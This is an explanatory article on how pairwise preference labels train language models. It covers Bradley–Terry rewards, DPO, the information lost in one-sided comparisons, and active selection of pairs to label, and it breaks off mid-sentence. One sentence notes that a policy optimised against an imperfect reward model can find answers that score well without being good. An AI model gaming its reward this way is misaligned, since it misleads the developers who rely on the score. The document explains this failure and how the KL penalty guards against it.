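# What pairwise comparisons lose when one answer is clearly better

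## How a choice between two answers trains a model

Pairwise comparison is a standard way to collect human judgments for training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better one. Developers gather thousands of these choices and adjust the model until answers like the winners become more probable and answers like the losers less so. The wider practice is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Each choice records which answer won but not by how much, which matters most when one answer is clearly better.

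Developers train a language model on comparisons only after two earlier stages. The model first learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a vast body of text. Developers then fine-tune it to imitate example answers. Researchers call the resulting model a policy, meaning a distribution over possible answers to a prompt, some far more probable than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains why imitation is not enough. Qualities such as tone, harmlessness and creativity have no single correct answer to copy, and people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one.

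The running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so it is good to check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. For training, the exchange is reduced to a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

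### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Marking each answer out of ten would preserve the size of the difference between them, but comparisons can be easier for raters to make. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. They showed contractors two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which one they preferred. The average choice took three to five seconds. The team found comparisons easier for people to give than absolute scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning what people wanted. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, similarly points out that a rater can say which of two written answers is better without knowing whether one deserves 7.3 or 8.1.

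Scores also need a scale that all raters share. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) says that raters have to learn which value belongs to which level of quality. It describes an image study in which researchers ran eight extra experiments to align the scores from seven sessions. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators made aesthetic judgments both by scoring and by comparing. One annotator's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10 to 81 percent. The rankings from comparisons agreed somewhat better. Each annotator's correlation with the group consensus was between 0.78 and 0.92 for comparisons and between 0.71 and 0.87 for scores.

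Pairwise comparison has no scale, so it avoids the calibration problem but doesn't record how much better one answer is than the other. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the format as simple but warns that it may hide the intensity of a preference.

### From choices to rewards

To train on choices, developers need a rule that links them to quality. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s as a way to rate players in tournaments. The model gives every answer a reward *r*, a number standing for how good the answer is, and assumes that

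P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of *z* between two rewards means odds of e^z to 1 in favour of the better answer.

| Gap in reward | Chance that the rater picks the better answer | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 99 to 1 |

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding five to the reward of both answers about South Africa changes no prediction, so comparisons alone cannot show whether both answers were good or both were poor. The unit of reward depends on how consistent the raters are, with a gap of 1 meaning that they choose the better answer 73 percent of the time. More careful raters would produce a larger gap between the same two answers. The basic model treats all raters as equally reliable,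 though Liu and colleagues describe extensions that give each rater a separate reliability.

The model is least believable in the bottom row of the table. People misread and misclick even on easy questions, but the model implies that mistakes vanish as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, which means the better answer wins at most 95 percent of comparisons, however large the gap.

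### One loss function, two uses

A model in training produces its own current rewards for the two answers. The chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's is the predicted gap. Training reduces a number called the loss, which for a single comparison is

loss = −log σ(predicted gap).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the rater chose the Ramaphosa answer, but an untrained model gives it a reward of 0.1 and the Zuma answer 0.3. The predicted gap is −0.2, so the rater's choice gets a probability of 45 percent and the loss is 0.80. Training widens the gap in favour of the chosen answer. At a predicted gap of 1 the loss is 0.31, and at 4.6 it is 0.01. The loss never reaches zero, so a wider gap always lowers it further. But the rate at which it falls as the gap widens is σ(−predicted gap), the probability the model still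 gives to the opposite choice, so each training step has less effect once the model agrees with the rater.

In the older form of RLHF, this loss trains a reward model. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace the output layer that predicts words with one that produces a single number. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the network condenses the prompt and answer into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the new layer can simply be a weighted sum of them. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually make only one pass through the comparisons, to avoid overfitting.

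The finished reward model can score answers that no person has read. The policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this stage. Training then maximises

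expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions differ and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is necessary because the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that strays too far can find answers that score well without being good. Developers still train this way. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe from September, includes such a stage without any new human labels: it takes its prompts from an older preference dataset and its rewards from an open reward model.

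Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised objective above has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

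reward = β log(policy probability / reference probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Both answers share a prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels the last term. The predicted gap is then β times the difference between two log-ratios, and the loss −log σ(predicted gap) can train the policy directly.

The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so every pair has a predicted gap of zero. If training triples the probability of the Ramaphosa answer and cuts that of the Zuma answer to a third, the log-ratios differ by 2.2. With β at 0.1, the predicted gap is 0.22, and the predicted probability of the user's choice rises from 50 to 55 percent. Each step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, again in proportion to σ(−predicted gap), so the pairs that the model orders wrongly have the most effect. Rafailov and colleagues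 found that without this weight the model could degenerate.

### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

Papers on this subject use "margin" or "gap" for any of three quantities. The *quality gap* is the true difference in reward between two answers. It appears in the Bradley–Terry formula, but nobody observes it. The *rated gap* is an outside estimate of the quality gap, calculated as the difference between the scores that a rater, a separate reward model, or a language model acting as judge gives the two answers. The *predicted gap* is the difference predicted by the model being trained, and it changes with every training step. Many papers call the rated gap the explicit reward margin and the predicted gap the implicit reward margin.

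*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair from a public dataset for which the rated gap and the predicted gap have opposite signs. The prompt gave the plot of the film *Zulu Dawn*, asked what Zulu soldiers are called, and told the model to output "No answer" if the question was unanswerable. The plot does not give the name, so "No answer" was correct. The reward model that labelled the dataset scored a wrong answer higher, for a rated gap of 6.2. The language model favoured the correct answer, with a predicted gap of −5.5. (Huang and colleagues computed this from the average log-probability per token, a variant of DPO's reward.) At −5.5 the gradient of the logistic loss is more than 99 percent of its maximum size, so training on this label would move the model strongly toward the wrong answer.

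Another pair in the same dataset is close to a tie. A user proposed a game of building a story one sentence at a time. One answer began "Sounds fun! I'm ready", the other "I'm ready! Let's do it", and both asked for the first sentence. The rated gap was 0.7 and the predicted gap was −0.8. The gaps have opposite signs here too, but neither is clearly wrong.

### What the stored label leaves out

A stored label shows which answer the rater chose, but not how much better the rater thought it was. Developers often collect that information. Lambert describes five-point forms that run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point form from early work at Anthropic. But developers most commonly reduce these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

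The discarded grades probably carry some information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 73.9 percent of the pairs they had first marked "much better" and 58.6 percent of those they had marked "slightly better". There were only 75 comparisons, so chance could account for the difference, though the Bradley–Terry model predicts a difference in this direction. Even the "much better" choices were far less repeatable than those in *one-sided comparisons*, where the verdict would almost always be the same on a second try.

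How much it matters that comparisons omit the size of the gap between answers depends on which answers developers pair. As models improve, fewer of their answers are plainly bad, and the important distinctions are between good ones. Much preference data still pairs a good answer with a poor one. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took the chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion. Huang and colleagues, following an earlier recipe, generated five answers to each prompt and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Zhao warns that obviously bad rejected answers teach only coarse preferences. However, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, found signs that some choices were arbitrary or concerned nearly identical answers.

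Many comparisons have an obvious winner. Researchers have proposed five ways for developers to deal with this, some of which conflict with each other.

- Developers can spend the labelling budget on the pairs whose verdicts would be most informative, the problem that *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) takes up.
- They can train on clear pairs and set the doubtful ones aside, as in *Less is More* (2025), which gives low priority to any pair that shows a small gap on even one measure.
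- They can build the size of the difference into the loss function, so that an answer with a large rated gap over its rival has to win by a larger target margin.
- They can ask raters how much better the chosen answer is and train on the reply, a kind of signal that *ResponseRank* (2025) tests on a dataset that separates clear preferences from slight ones.
- Or they can stop pairing good answers with poor ones and have raters compare strong answers closely with each other.

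## How much a one-sided comparison can teach

Researchers propose different remedies but agree on the statistical problem. When nearly every rater would pick the same answer, one more label reveals little about how much better that answer is. Training on that label also has little effect on a model that already predicts it. These two effects are separate, because the first depends on the true quality gap and the second on the model's current predictions.

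### What a label reveals about the quality gap

Suppose a developer wants to measure the quality gap *d* between two answers and asks many raters to compare them independently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each rater picks the better answer with probability p = σ(d). Let *y* be 1 when a rater picks the better answer and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of one label is then

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

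A label is informative about *d* if this quantity changes a lot when *d* changes a little. The logistic function has slope p(1 − p), which simplifies the derivative of the log-probability to y − p. Fisher information is the variance of that derivative, so

information per label = p(1 − p).

Information from independent labels adds up, and the variance of an unbiased estimate can't be lower than the inverse of the total. With *n* labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is therefore about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)).

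| Chance that the better answer wins | Quality gap | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 44 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 404 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.0010 | about 4,000 |

For large gaps p(1 − p) is close to e^(−d), so the number of labels required grows exponentially with the gap.

The estimate of a large gap depends on upsets, the rare labels that favour the worse answer. If the better answer wins 99 percent of the time, about 4 of the 404 labels will be upsets. The best estimate of the gap is the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses, which is 4.6 with four upsets, 5.3 with two and 3.9 with eight. A few careless clicks can therefore change the estimate as much as a real difference in quality.

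The labels measure the win rate precisely. After 404 labels, its standard error is half a percentage point for a pair with a 99 percent win rate and 2.5 points for an even pair. But the logistic curve is almost flat near certainty. When the win rate rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, a change of less than one percentage point, the gap between the two answers' scores grows by 2.3, which is more than it grows between 50 and 90 percent.

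A reward model learns weights that turn an answer's features into a reward, rather than estimating each gap separately, so one comparison can inform the weights behind many gaps. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) give the Fisher information for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Each comparison contributes p(1 − p) multiplied by a term that grows with the square of the difference between the two answers' features. They compare a one-sided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

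The feature term is larger for pairs that differ more, so a tie is not the best pair for learning weights. In the simplest case, with one feature and one unknown weight, the information peaks when the better answer wins about 92 percent of the time. A pair with a 99 percent win rate gives slightly more information than one with a 73 percent win rate, but at 99.9 percent the information is only about a ninth of its peak. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend pairs with moderate differences in reward.

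### What a label changes in the model

A label's effect on training depends on *g*, the predicted gap in favour of the answer that the rater chose. The derivative of the loss, −log σ(g), is −(1 − σ(g)), so the label pushes *g* up with strength 1 − σ(g).

If the model already gives the rater's choice a 99 percent probability, the label's push on the model is 0.01. If the model favours the wrong answer and gives the rater's choice only 10 percent, the push is 0.9. The second label has 90 times the effect of the first, even if raters find both pairs equally obvious.

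A label can push a model strongly while giving very little information about the size of the quality gap. Nearly every rater would prefer the Ramaphosa answer to the Zuma answer. If a model favours the Zuma answer, the first label corrects it strongly but hardly helps to establish whether the gap is 4 or 7. In a near-tie that the model already correctly predicts at 50 percent, every label has the maximum information of 0.25 and produces a push of 0.5. Half the labels push one way and half the other, so on average the model stays where it is.

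Averaged over many labels, the push equals the true probability minus the predicted one. Suppose a model's predicted gap is wrong by one unit. If the true gap is 0 and the model predicts 1, the average push has a size of 0.23. If the true gap is 4.6 and the model predicts 3.6, the average push is only 0.017. Training therefore fixes a wrong direction quickly but is slow to correct the size of a large gap.

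Some update rules include the p(1 − p) factor directly. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that makes larger updates when its current estimate is more uncertain. As the predicted gap grows, the filter makes small updates or none. This would also slow the correction of confident mistakes, which the logistic loss corrects fastest.

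In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed that the change in a network's parameters depends on both the push on the predicted gap and how far apart the network places the two answers in its internal representation. For the final layer, the size of the gradient is exactly 1 − σ(g) times that distance. Among pairs with nearly the same predicted gap, they found that gradients still grew with the distance.

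Xie and colleagues give two examples in which one answer is clearly better. In the first, the chosen answer refuses a harmful request and the rejected one complies. The texts look very different, so the network places them far apart. In the second, two programs are almost identical, but one contains a logical error. The network places these close together and learns little from the label, even if it ranks them wrongly. In RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Xie and colleagues rescaled the loss to offset the effect of distance and gained over 5 percent on the reasoning category. So a single small error can make a comparison one-sided, and a network trained with the standard loss may learn too little from it for reasons unrelated to the gap in quality.

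### Comparing two good answers through a weak one

Developers who pair every good answer with a poor one collect no direct comparisons between the good ones. They can still use the Bradley–Terry model to infer how the good answers compare with each other, but this takes many comparisons.

Suppose answers A and B both name Ramaphosa, A gives slightly more useful detail, and C is the Zuma answer. Raters prefer A to C 99 percent of the time and B to C 98 percent of the time, or odds of 99 to 1 and 49 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, dividing the first odds by the second gives the odds for A against B, about 2 to 1, so raters would prefer A to B 67 percent of the time. This substantial preference appears as a difference of only one percentage point in the comparisons with C.

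A developer might require the difference between A and B to be at least two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. With *n* comparisons for each answer, the standard error of the difference between their win rates is √((0.0099 + 0.0196) / n). It falls to half a percentage point, half the one-point gap between the win rates, at n = 1,180, or 2,360 comparisons in total. Even then, the conclusion would depend on about 12 losses for A and 24 for B. If raters compare A with B directly, A's lead over an even split is 17 percentage points. The standard error for an even pair is 0.5/√n, which falls to half that lead after about 35 comparisons.

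Random mistakes make it even harder to compare A with B through their results against C. If raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, A would beat C in 94.1 percent of comparisons and B would beat C in 93.2 percent. These rates are close because most of C's wins would come from random answers.

| | Through C | Directly |
|---|---|---|
| Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly | 1,180 comparisons for each answer | 35 comparisons |
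| Raters answer at random 10 percent of the time | about 5,900 for each answer | 43 comparisons |

A developer who ignored the random answers would also underestimate the preference for A. Under the basic model, rates of 94.1 and 93.2 percent imply that A beats B 54 percent of the time, but the true figure is 67 percent.

The same problem affects leaderboards that compare every language model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as anchors on the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark, with language models as judges. On about 500 of the prompts, OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, beat every other model, so those comparisons didn't help rank its opponents. With DeepSeek-v3 as judge, the agreement between an anchor's ranking and the ranking from all possible pairs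 was 0.82 for o3, 0.83 for the weak Llama 4 Maverick and 0.96 for the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts it would take to tell two models apart. If one model did better on 55 percent of the prompts where their results against the anchor differed, the test would require 617 such prompts. With o3 as anchor, the results of a typical pair of models differed on only 45 percent of prompts, so the test would require 1,372 prompts in total, and the benchmark has 750. Their study concerns evaluation, which ranks models, but reward-model training has the same difficulty when good answers are compared only with bad ones and not with each other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) identifies the margin between the answers in each pair and the way comparisons connect answers as the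 two factors that govern how efficiently a model learns.

### Small errors near certainty

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analysed the same arrangement with the same percentages. They considered two models, trained on the same data, that both learn that B beats C 98 percent of the time but differ slightly on how often A beats C. The first learns 99.99 percent and the second 98.01 percent. The first model then infers that A beats B 99.5 percent of the time, and the second infers 50 percent. (The paper prints 96 percent for the first model, but its formula gives 99.5.) A difference of about two percentage points on a pair in the data therefore changes the prediction for a pair outside it from near-certainty to a tie.

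The Fisher information explains the size of the swing. When the probability for A against C changes slightly, the inferred probability for A against B changes by a multiple of

p_AB(1 − p_AB) / p_AC(1 − p_AC) = 0.221 / 0.0099 ≈ 22.

The denominator is the information in one comparison of A with C. As the outcome of that comparison approaches certainty, the denominator approaches zero, and Xu and Kankanhalli proved that the multiple can grow without limit. Their proof covers any model in which the probability is a smooth, symmetric function of the difference in rewards, so replacing the logistic curve with another such function would not remove the problem.

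They also used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99 percent of examples. The share in which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five points, and no example compared the first with the third. The researchers then asked each trained model 200 times which animal it preferred. Its preference between the first and third animals swung from near 0 to near 100 percent after comparatively small changes in the data. Some large swings occurred outside the region where the theory predicts them, so the experiment supports the general warning better than the exact formula. The researchers tentatively attribute those swings to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training.

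Xu and Kankanhalli describe a trade-off between modelling strong preferences faithfully, which can make predictions elsewhere unstable, and deliberately weakening those preferences to make the model more stable. They suggest that faithful modelling may suit a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain. Asking raters to rank three or more answers at once would also reduce the instability, but such rankings cost more to collect.

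### When no label contradicts the others

In the extreme case, which statisticians call separation, every label on a pair agrees. If *n* raters all choose A over C, a gap of *d* gives those labels a probability of σ(d)^n. This probability keeps rising as *d* grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

Separation can also affect answers that nobody compared directly. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain a condition that Ford established in 1957. The best-fitting rewards are all finite only if the answers cannot be divided into two groups where one group won every comparison against the other. They also explain that when this condition fails, some pairs get a fitted probability of exactly 0 or 1, and others get no determinate probability.

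Suppose a developer compares each of A and B with C 100 times, with the same win rates of 99 and 98 percent as before. The model's estimate of how A compares with B then depends on how many times C beats each of them.

| Result of the 100 comparisons for each answer | How often this happens | Fitted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B each lose to C at least once | 55% | Between 0 and 100% |
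| Only B loses to C | 32% | 100% |
| Only A loses to C | 8% | 0% |
| Neither loses to C | 5% | Undetermined |

In 40 percent of such studies, the best-fitting model would be certain about a pair that nobody compared, when the true probability is 67 percent. This is more likely when the data contain little information. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) gives a condition under which finite estimates exist with high probability. The condition depends on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which corresponds to the combination of rewards that the data determine least precisely.

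Preference datasets for language models usually contain one label, or at most a few, per pair. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) considered an idealised case in which no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy can adjust each answer's probability freely. They proved that DPO's loss is then lowest when every predicted gap is infinite, whatever the value of β, though a larger β can slow the approach to that solution. The rejected answers must then have zero probability, but the chosen answers can also have almost none, with the remaining probability on text that appears nowhere in the data.

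*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when one answer is certain to be preferred, the implied reward gap is infinite and overwhelms the penalty for drifting from the reference model, however strong that penalty is. A 99 percent preference implies a finite gap, but to predict it with β at 0.1, DPO still has to multiply the reference model's odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by 99^10, or about 10^20. The paper also points out that ordinary preferences can look certain in a small sample. If raters prefer an answer 80 percent of the time, three raters will all choose it 51 percent of the time.

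In practice, predicted gaps stay finite because training stops early and the network uses the same parameters for many pairs. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that separate reward models tend to underfit labels that look certain, which helps keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO lacks that protection, so they proposed a loss with a finite target. Without such a target, the predicted gap for a pair with no contradictory labels depends partly on how long training ran, so developers cannot treat it as a measure of how much better the chosen answer is.

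### What a certain verdict still gives

A one-sided comparison reveals little about the size of the gap, but it shows which answer is better with almost no noise. When 99 percent of labels favor one answer, a single label identifies the better answer with 99 percent reliability. When only 55 percent do, it takes about 400 labels for the lead to reach two standard errors. Zhao warns that overly similar pairs may produce noisy and expensive labels. A reliable verdict from a single label is especially useful if the model could not have predicted its direction.

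Error-free preferences can make the error of an estimate shrink faster as data grows. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) studies how to estimate the parameters of a probability distribution, such as the centre of a normal curve, from samples and error-free preferences between them. The error of an ordinary estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data. But each preference rules out every parameter value that would have produced the opposite preference. The error of an estimate that satisfies all these constraints shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so 100 times as much data reduces it by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

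*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026), a follow-up on labels for single observations, finds that estimators reach this faster rate only if they treat labels as hard constraints. Estimators based on smooth losses keep the slower rate and may even converge on the wrong value. Ordinary reward-model training uses the logistic loss, which is smooth, so it probably does not get the faster rate. Hard constraints would also be risky with human raters, since a single misclick could rule out the true value.

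For training a policy, the order of the answers may be enough. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much true reward a policy can gain from *M* comparisons. In their model, each possible answer has a reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, and a given prompt makes a fraction *a* of the answers suitable. The policy may move a KL divergence of at most *K* from a reference policy that has no information about the rewards. They proved that the average gain over the reference policy cannot exceed

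s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2aM)}).

This ceiling is the same for deterministic labels, where the better answer always wins, and for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. With or without noise, *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different answers, and the policy has no information about the rest. It can therefore do no better than choose the best suitable answer among those compared.

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a policy can come within a constant factor of this ceiling. Their construction takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair once. With deterministic labels, this gives the complete order, so the policy can pick the highest-ranked suitable answer. With noisy labels, the policy can rank answers by the share of comparisons each one won, because each answer is compared with many others and the errors average out. Noise lowers the guaranteed gain by a factor that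 depends on how noisy the labels are relative to the spread of rewards, but the gain still grows in proportion to √min{K, log M}. In the limit of many comparisons and a large divergence budget, the guarantees for the two kinds of label become the same.

A test of the prediction used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. Smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, were trained on up to 300,000 pairs that it labelled. In the noisy version, 33.6 percent of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. A curve based on √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak true reward with noiseless labels and 95 to 96 percent with noisy ones, though a curve based on log M fitted almost as well. Under the predicted law, more data brings only slow improvement, because √log M rises by just 40 percent between 600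 and 300,000 comparisons.

The deterministic labels in this work don't record the size of the gaps between answers, yet they support as much growth in reward as noisy labels, from which a developer could in principle estimate those gaps. This weakens the argument against one-sided comparisons based on their loss of Fisher information. However, the deterministic labeller reveals the complete order because it also decides close pairs without error. Human raters are nearly certain only when one answer is much better. In datasets that pair good answers with poor ones, their near-certain verdicts can show that two good answers, A and B, are both better than a poor answer, C, but not whether A is better than B.

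## The case for labelling the most informative pairs

Generating another answer costs far less than paying someone to judge it. Sixteen answers to one prompt make 120 pairs, so a developer who can afford one label per prompt leaves 119 unlabelled. Many developers choose the pair at random. Others pair the highest-scoring answer with a poor one, but *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) points out that this takes several annotations per prompt. Supporters of active selection would instead estimate how much a model would learn from each label and pay only for the most useful ones, without changing the rater's task or the loss function.

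The method comes from optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics. Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons*, applied it to problems such as medical diagnosis, where an expert can say which of two patients is more seriously ill but does not have time to compare every pair.

### How optimal design chooses a set of pairs

The developer first represents each answer as a list of features, such as the numbers a reward model passes to its final layer. The unknowns are the weights that turn this list into a reward. A comparison of two answers depends only on the difference *z* between their lists.

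Each pair then contributes a matrix of information about the weights:

p(1 − p) · z zᵀ

Here *p* is the chance that the better answer wins, and the outer product z zᵀ is a square matrix that holds the product of every two entries of *z*. The first factor is large when the verdict is uncertain, and the second when the answers differ a lot. The developer adds up the matrices for each possible set of pairs and picks the set whose total has the largest determinant, a criterion statisticians call D-optimality. A larger determinant means that a smaller region of weights remains plausible after labelling.

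Suppose answers have two features, accuracy and detail, each with a true weight of 1. A developer can buy 100 labels, and the answers in every available pair differ by one unit in either accuracy or detail.

| Labels on pairs that differ in accuracy | Labels on pairs that differ in detail | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 35 |
| 50 | 50 | 97 |

Every label in this example is equally informative on its own. The determinant is zero in the top row because 100 labels about accuracy leave the weight on detail unknown. D-optimality therefore spreads labels across pairs that differ in different ways, which a rule that scores each pair separately cannot do.

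The matrix depends on *p*, which depends on the weights that the labels are supposed to reveal, so developers usually work in rounds. They estimate *p* with the current model, choose a batch of pairs, collect the labels, retrain and choose again. There are also far too many possible sets to compare them all, so Guo and colleagues built the set one pair at a time, always adding the pair that raised the determinant most. This greedy method achieves at least 63 percent of the largest possible gain in the logarithm of the determinant. Their fast version selected from more than 100 million pairs with 400 features in under an hour, while a direct implementation took more than ten days.

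### Why the best pair is often not a tie

A simpler rule would be to ask raters about the pairs that the current model predicts closest to 50 percent. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and so the most informative. Its selection methods led to more accurate reward models than existing baselines did. But p(1 − p) is only one of the two factors in a pair's information, and two answers that tie are often nearly the same.

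The 92 percent peak mentioned earlier follows from a short calculation for one feature. Let its weight be *w*, so that a difference of *z* produces a quality gap of u = wz. The information about *w* is

z² σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) = u² σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) / w².

Since *w* is the same for every pair, the best pair is the one that maximises u² σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives 2/u = 2σ(u) − 1. The right-hand side equals tanh(u/2), so the condition is

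u · tanh(u/2) = 2.

The solution is a gap of about 2.4, at which the better answer wins 92 percent of the time.

| Chance that the better answer wins | Quality gap | Information about the weight, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 2% |
| 73% | 1.0 | 45% |
| 80% | 1.4 | 70% |
| 92% | 2.4 | 100% |
| 97% | 3.5 | 80% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 48% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 11% |

When the gap between two answers is small, doubling it almost quadruples the information. Once the gap is large, widening it further reduces the information because the verdict is already almost certain. Any pair with a win rate between 80 and 97 percent gives at least 70 percent of the maximum information.

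With many features, the same calculation applies when the developer knows the relative weights but not their overall size. Pairs whose answers have equal reward give no information about that size, because doubling all the weights leaves every prediction at 50 percent. If a set contains only such ties, its determinant is zero however many labels it has.

Ties can still be the best way to learn a trade-off, provided the answers differ enough in the qualities being traded off. In the example with accuracy and detail, suppose one answer is 2.4 units more accurate and the other is 2.4 units more detailed, so the gap is zero. If the developer already knows the weight on detail, the label's information about the weight on accuracy is 0.25 × 2.4² = 1.44, compared with 0.44 for the best pair that differs in accuracy alone. If both differences shrink to 0.1 units, the label is still equally likely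 to favour either answer, but the information falls to 0.0025.

Some selection rules make this distinction without Fisher information. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* draws many reward models that are plausible given the labels so far, then selects the pair whose label is expected to reveal most about which model is right. If half the models give one answer a 95 percent probability and the other half give it 5 percent, the label is expected to provide about 0.7 bits of information. If every model predicts 50 percent, the label provides none. The average prediction is 50 percent in both cases, so a rule that used only the average would score both pairs the same.

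### A comparison of selection rules

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on answers from three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round they drew 500 prompts, formed a pool of 20,000 candidate pairs and used each rule to select 125 to 1,000 of them. An existing reward model supplied the labels instead of people. They then retrained their own reward model, a small network that takes a language model's representation of the text as input. They checked how well it ranked 500 new answers to each test prompt and how good its top-ranked answer was.

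D-optimality gave the best results on both datasets with all three models, and varied less between runs. The alternatives included the near-tie rule, a rule that picks the pairs with the largest predicted gap, and a version of D-optimality without the p(1 − p) factor. Small batches with frequent retraining worked best, and retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes.

In a demonstration with two features, the near-tie rule picked pairs with similar rewards, much as random choice did. The largest-gap rule compared extreme answers with many others. D-optimality often compared several varied answers with the same one, which also links those answers to each other.

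Most rules became more efficient when Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts, and the near-tie rule improved the most. This fits the calculation above. Two answers to different prompts can have equal reward and still differ in many features, so a near-tie between them is more informative than one between answers to the same prompt.

The main weakness of this evidence is that a reward model supplied the labels. Its labels don't contain the errors people make when they are tired or misread an answer, so the experiment shows only that D-optimality uses consistent labels efficiently. A developer who employs people also needs to know how well it works with labels that contain those errors.

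### Choosing the rater along with the pair

Human raters differ in reliability, and a developer can choose who sees which pair. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave each rater a reliability *b* for each topic, so that the rater picks the better answer with probability p = σ(b × gap). The information from one label becomes

b² p(1 − p) · z zᵀ.

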